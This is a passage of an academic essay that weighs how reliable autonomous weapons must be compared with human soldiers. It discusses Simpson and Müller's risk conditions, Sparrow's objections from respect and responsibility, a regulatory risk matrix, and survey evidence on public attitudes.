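Simpson and Müller then ask whether the tolerance level for a weapon can be anything short of perfection. The objection to allowing any failures is that an army that sends robots instead of soldiers removes the risk to its own side and imposes a new one on enemy civilians, who have not agreed to it and gain nothing from it. They answer by comparing policies for protecting 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. The philosopher James Lenman devised policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G and H.

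| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than Policy E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer. Lenman rejects it, as do Simpson and Müller, because nobody could justify it to those million people. Policy G also treats people unequally, but everyone's risk falls. Policy H would be fairer than G because it shares the remaining risk equally.

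Replacing soldiers with robots can resemble G. The soldiers stay at home and face no risk, while enemy civilians face some, but less than if soldiers had attacked. H has no equivalent here, because soldiers at home cannot take on part of the civilians' risk. Simpson and Müller compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before.

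From this they derive two conditions, and the more demanding one sets the tolerance level:

- Enemy civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes the robots than from an all-human force.
- That risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

### Testing the two conditions

Both conditions are stricter than parity. A machine that puts civilians at the same risk as soldiers do fails the first condition. At a threshold of 1.9, the invented machine attacks a smaller share of civilians than the human does, so it satisfies the first condition if both encounter the same number of civilians. But it could fail the second, because a threshold of 2.145 would spare more civilians and still find as many fighters as the human does.

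It is more sensible to read the second condition as requiring the risk to be as low as possible while the weapon still does its job, which means someone has to decide how many fighters it must find. Taken literally, the condition would require an even higher threshold, since a robot that never fires poses the least risk. Simpson and Müller clearly don't intend that, because they want weapons with real military uses, such as stopping Russian armour at the Ukrainian border. It's also unclear whether an army may take cost into account. An engineer may decline to strengthen a bridge because it costs too much, but "technologically feasible" suggests that an army may not use cost as an excuse.

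The conditions conflict with the aim of minimising the total harm from errors. In the earlier example of the better detector, where a tenth of contacts were fighters, the machine attacked 0.11% of civilians at the setting that minimised this harm, while the human attacked 0.06%. The first condition rules out that setting, however many more fighters the machine finds. Raising the threshold from 3.05 to 3.3 solves this, because the machine then attacks 0.05% of civilians and still finds 21% of fighters, compared with the human's 11%.

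The second condition could raise the threshold to 3.75. At that setting the machine finds 11% of fighters, the same as the human, and attacks less than a sixth as many civilians. Moving there from the lowest-cost setting lets about 19 more fighters escape for each additional civilian spared. Someone who thinks a civilian's death is as bad as ten missed fighters would call that excessive. Simpson and Müller could reply that the army imposes the risk and so owes civilians every reasonable precaution, but their argument does not show that civilians should get all the benefit of a better machine.

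The first condition has the advantage of covering the risk civilians face from a whole force, so a weapon with a low error rate per decision could still fail if it encountered more civilians. But the condition needs an extra rule, because it compares only the risk to civilians in general. The hypothetical machine that attacked fewer civilians overall but more armed hunters would pass, even though the hunters would be in the same position as the unlucky million under policy F. The extra rule could forbid raising the risk to any identifiable group.

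The harder problem is that nobody knows how much risk an all-human force poses. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that experts disagree about whether robots will reduce that risk. Their comparison also assumes that the war will happen either way. They say that meeting the two conditions is necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be permissible, and they take seriously the worry that robots would make wars more likely.

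### Soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives

The first condition implies a position in an older dispute about whether an army may protect its soldiers by putting enemy civilians at greater risk. In 2005, writing about Israel's fight against terrorism, Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued that it may. Avishai Margalit, Michael Walzer, Jeff McMahan and several other philosophers disagreed.

Suppose an assault by soldiers would kill ten civilians and eight of the soldiers, while an assault by robots would kill twelve civilians and no soldiers. The robots would cause six fewer deaths. A government might choose them because it has a special duty to protect its own people, including conscripts who never chose to fight. One objection is that soldiers are armed, trained and help create the danger, while the civilians just live there. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory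 Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a principle of "due care" in just war theory, under which soldiers must accept more risk to themselves to make sure they hit only the right target. Simpson and Müller would forbid the robots in this example because they reject accepting more civilian deaths to save soldiers.

Now suppose the robots would kill ten civilians instead of twelve. No civilian is at greater risk, and eight soldiers live. Simpson and Müller's first condition would still exclude the robots, because it requires the risk to civilians to fall. That is hard to justify to the soldiers' families, and Riesen's argument for parity is strongest here. But in practice, no test can show that two risks are exactly equal. An army that claimed parity might be putting civilians at somewhat greater risk without knowing it, and requiring a small improvement would guard against this.

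The dispute matters less once robots have replaced the soldiers, because raising the robots' threshold no longer endangers soldiers. Even someone who agrees with Kasher and Yadlin could therefore ask why the army doesn't set the robots to spare the two extra civilians. To give a good answer, the army would have to point to other people whom the escaped fighters might kill.

### Sparrow's case for perfection

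The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that human performance is the right comparison. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he considers a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants. The soldier could not defend this by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard may be perfection when innocent lives are at stake. People can reasonably demand perfect conduct from soldiers even though soldiers seldom achieve it. He thinks an army that uses a machine it expects to break the rules can defend doing so only by treating the number of civilian deaths as all that matters.

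His example is a weaker objection to parity than it seems. A soldier who takes proper care and still mistakes a farmer for a fighter has killed neither deliberately nor negligently. A commander who sends a hundred soldiers into a town can predict that some will make mistakes, so a rule against using shooters who are predictably going to make mistakes would exclude soldiers too. Simpson and Müller also show that someone can care about each person's risk, not just the total number of deaths, and still accept an imperfect machine.

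Sparrow has a stronger reply to the argument that civilians would choose the machines. Some defenders of drones cite evidence that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because the attacker threatens civilians with something worse if they refuse. The same objection applies to Simpson and Müller's comparison with an all-human force, because the attacker would be responsible for that danger too, whereas the dam's builders had not threatened to flood the villagers below. If the war is unjust, the attacker should not be endangering civilians with either soldiers or robots. But this is a reason not to fight, and an army that fights anyway does more harm if it uses the more dangerous method.

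### Respect and responsibility

Sparrow's main objection is that when a machine chooses the target, nobody has decided whether this person should live or die, and that seems profoundly disrespectful. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people at war must still treat each other as persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy has at least made a decision about that human being. The objection does not depend on error rates, and it applies even to attacks on enemy soldiers.

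Sparrow sees a weakness in this argument because it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, just like an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away without knowing who is there. Few people think every such missile strike is wrong because the officer doesn't know who will be hit. He therefore relies on a second argument, about what an action expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because it shows contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared social understandings. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. He admits this is a weaker foundation than critics of the weapons might like, but considers it strong enough to support a ban.

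Simpson and Müller reply that such feelings will probably change as robots become ordinary. Shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and armies now regard artillery as a normal way to kill from a distance. They may be right that people will stop objecting, but that wouldn't show that the objection is mistaken now, since people might also get used to something they ought to reject.

Sparrow's earlier argument, from 2007, concerned responsibility. He asked whom a court could try if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He argued that the designers did not control what the machine learned, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. He concluded that armies should not use weapons whose killings leave nobody responsible.

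Simpson and Müller answer by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers. The children are not fully responsible for the people they kill, but their commanders are, because they gave weapons to people who lacked the competence to use them. An army that sends out an incompetent machine is responsible in the same way. This answer works well when someone was reckless or negligent, but less well for a death within the permitted error rate, for which Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame. They think this is tolerable because people accept it with bridges and medicines, although the people endangered by a bridge or a medicine usually benefit from it too.

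### Setting the limit by risk

Blanchard and colleagues propose deciding the acceptable level of error case by case. They start by estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, taking into account the weapon's munitions, the people nearby and safeguards such as remote deactivation. Their illustrative chart converts the two estimates into a level of risk:

| Severity of harm | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
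|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The chart is too coarse to help choose between parity and a stricter standard. Mistaken-engagement rates of 1.6%, 5% and 10% would all fall in the first column. If a mistaken attack counts as serious harm, the chart rates all three risks as negligible, even though a weapon with a 10% rate would attack about 100 of every 1,000 civilians it encountered. It also does not specify whether the likelihood refers to one decision, one mission or a whole war. Blanchard and colleagues present the chart as a starting point and discuss replacing its boxes with continuous scales.

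Their suggestion for handling uncertainty is more useful: a risk estimated at under 20% on weak evidence could be treated as if it were in the next higher column. The risk rating for a serious harm would then rise from negligible to high, which would give developers a reason to test their weapons properly.

The community affected then decides how much risk it will accept. Blanchard and colleagues suggest comparing the principle at risk, such as distinction, with the military interest in using the weapon:

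- Ratio = (damage to the principle × weight of the principle) / (importance of the military interest × weight of that interest)

A high ratio favours protecting the principle. In a hypothetical case, the two weights are equal, the damage scores 4 and the military interest scores 2. The ratio is 2, which counts against the weapon. If the army persuades people that its interest also scores 4, the ratio falls to 1 and the two sides balance, although the weapon is no safer. Under Simpson and Müller's first condition, no military interest can justify putting civilians at greater risk than soldiers would, so raising the interest's score would make no difference.

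Blanchard and colleagues leave the choice of numbers to an international forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They recognise that it is hard to say who belongs to the community that should decide. States could not even keep the word "reliable" in the Geneva talks, so agreeing on numbers would probably be harder still.

### What the public asks for

In a survey that closed in October 2007, 66% of the 430 people who gave usable answers wanted robots to meet a higher ethical standard than soldiers, 32% wanted the same standard and 2% a lower one (Moshkina and Arkin, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*). Among respondents with military experience, 58% wanted a higher standard, compared with 70% of those with no background in the armed forces, policymaking or robotics. Most respondents therefore wanted more than Arkin's own comparison with soldiers requires.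 However, the participants were volunteers, more than half had experience in robotics research, and the question did not ask how many mistaken killings would be acceptable. In the same survey, 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start.

A later experiment tested how error rates affect people's choices. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander could use either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one to attack a suspected training camp in a village, and participants said which they preferred. The researchers randomly varied the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The paper reports the first percentage in the table, and its odds ratios imply the others.

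| Information about the risk | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

Most participants preferred a human pilot when the risks were equal, but a majority chose the machine when it had a modest advantage. A larger advantage made no significant difference. Participants did not seem to require a machine that was near-perfect or many times better than a human. The result at equal risk is weaker evidence against parity than it looks, because choosing the piloted drone there did not increase the risk to civilians, so even someone with only a slight preference for human control would choose it.

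The experiment has other limits. Participants who answered "neither" had to choose a drone anyway, so the figures show which drone people preferred, not whether they found it acceptable. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which introduces a follow-up study in several countries, warns that scenarios involving terrorists may increase approval.

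Rosendorf and colleagues also tested concerns about responsibility and dignity. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone people preferred. Although 41% considered killing by a computer program less ethical than killing by a human pilot, 71% saw no difference in human dignity. The dignity finding poses a difficulty for Sparrow's argument, which depends partly on a shared feeling that such killing is disrespectful. He could reply that the 41% had the right intuition but did not call it dignity.

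Public opinion also varies with the question asked. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2015 survey in which 71% of respondents wanted their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. A 2024 study in Japan found no significant preference between the two.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which covered 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system had the least support in every country, but Britain was the only country where its average score (3.89) was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Believing that AI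 benefits society predicted support for the system about four times as strongly as moral opposition to such weapons predicted rejection. The survey did not mention error rates, so it can't show whether people would accept human parity. Support might have been lower if the question had described an attacking weapon.

### Is it prejudice to ask more of a machine?

Some of the resistance is probably prejudice, or at least judgement without evidence. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 Americans to guess the risk of misidentifying targets, the average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one, although the scenario gave no information about either. Their paper also cites research showing that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies that found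 the same reluctance in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. Lacking a mind could matter if a decision calls for mercy, but it does not show that a machine will mistake more civilians for combatants.

There are also good reasons to hold machines to a stricter standard. A weapon may make more errors in war than in trials, so an army that wants to be sure it matches soldiers should require it to outperform them in trials. Cummings's demand that weapons be "significantly better" than humans can provide this margin. A fault shared by many weapons could also kill many people before anyone stopped it. And because a robot has no life of its own to protect, it can often wait for stronger evidence before firing.

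These reasons justify different margins in different situations, and some can stop applying. The margin for uncertainty should shrink as realistic tests provide more evidence. The argument about waiting is weaker where holding fire endangers other people. Other facts about machines could justify less caution, such as the ability to correct a fault in every copy. A fixed rule that machines must be ten times better than soldiers would ignore these differences, and in some situations it would keep soldiers in roles where machines would kill fewer civilians.

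Requiring autonomous weapons to make fewer errors than humans by a fixed margin also wouldn't satisfy someone who agrees with Sparrow about respect, because a machine that makes a tenth as many mistakes as a human still selects which people to kill.

One way to check whether a stricter standard for machines reflects prejudice is to ask whether the reason for it would also apply to people. If uncertainty about performance justifies a stricter standard for a new machine, it should also justify one for a new infantry unit that nobody has tested among civilians. Someone who accepts the untested unit but demands near-perfection from the machine needs another reason, such as the risk that every copy of the machine has the same fault.
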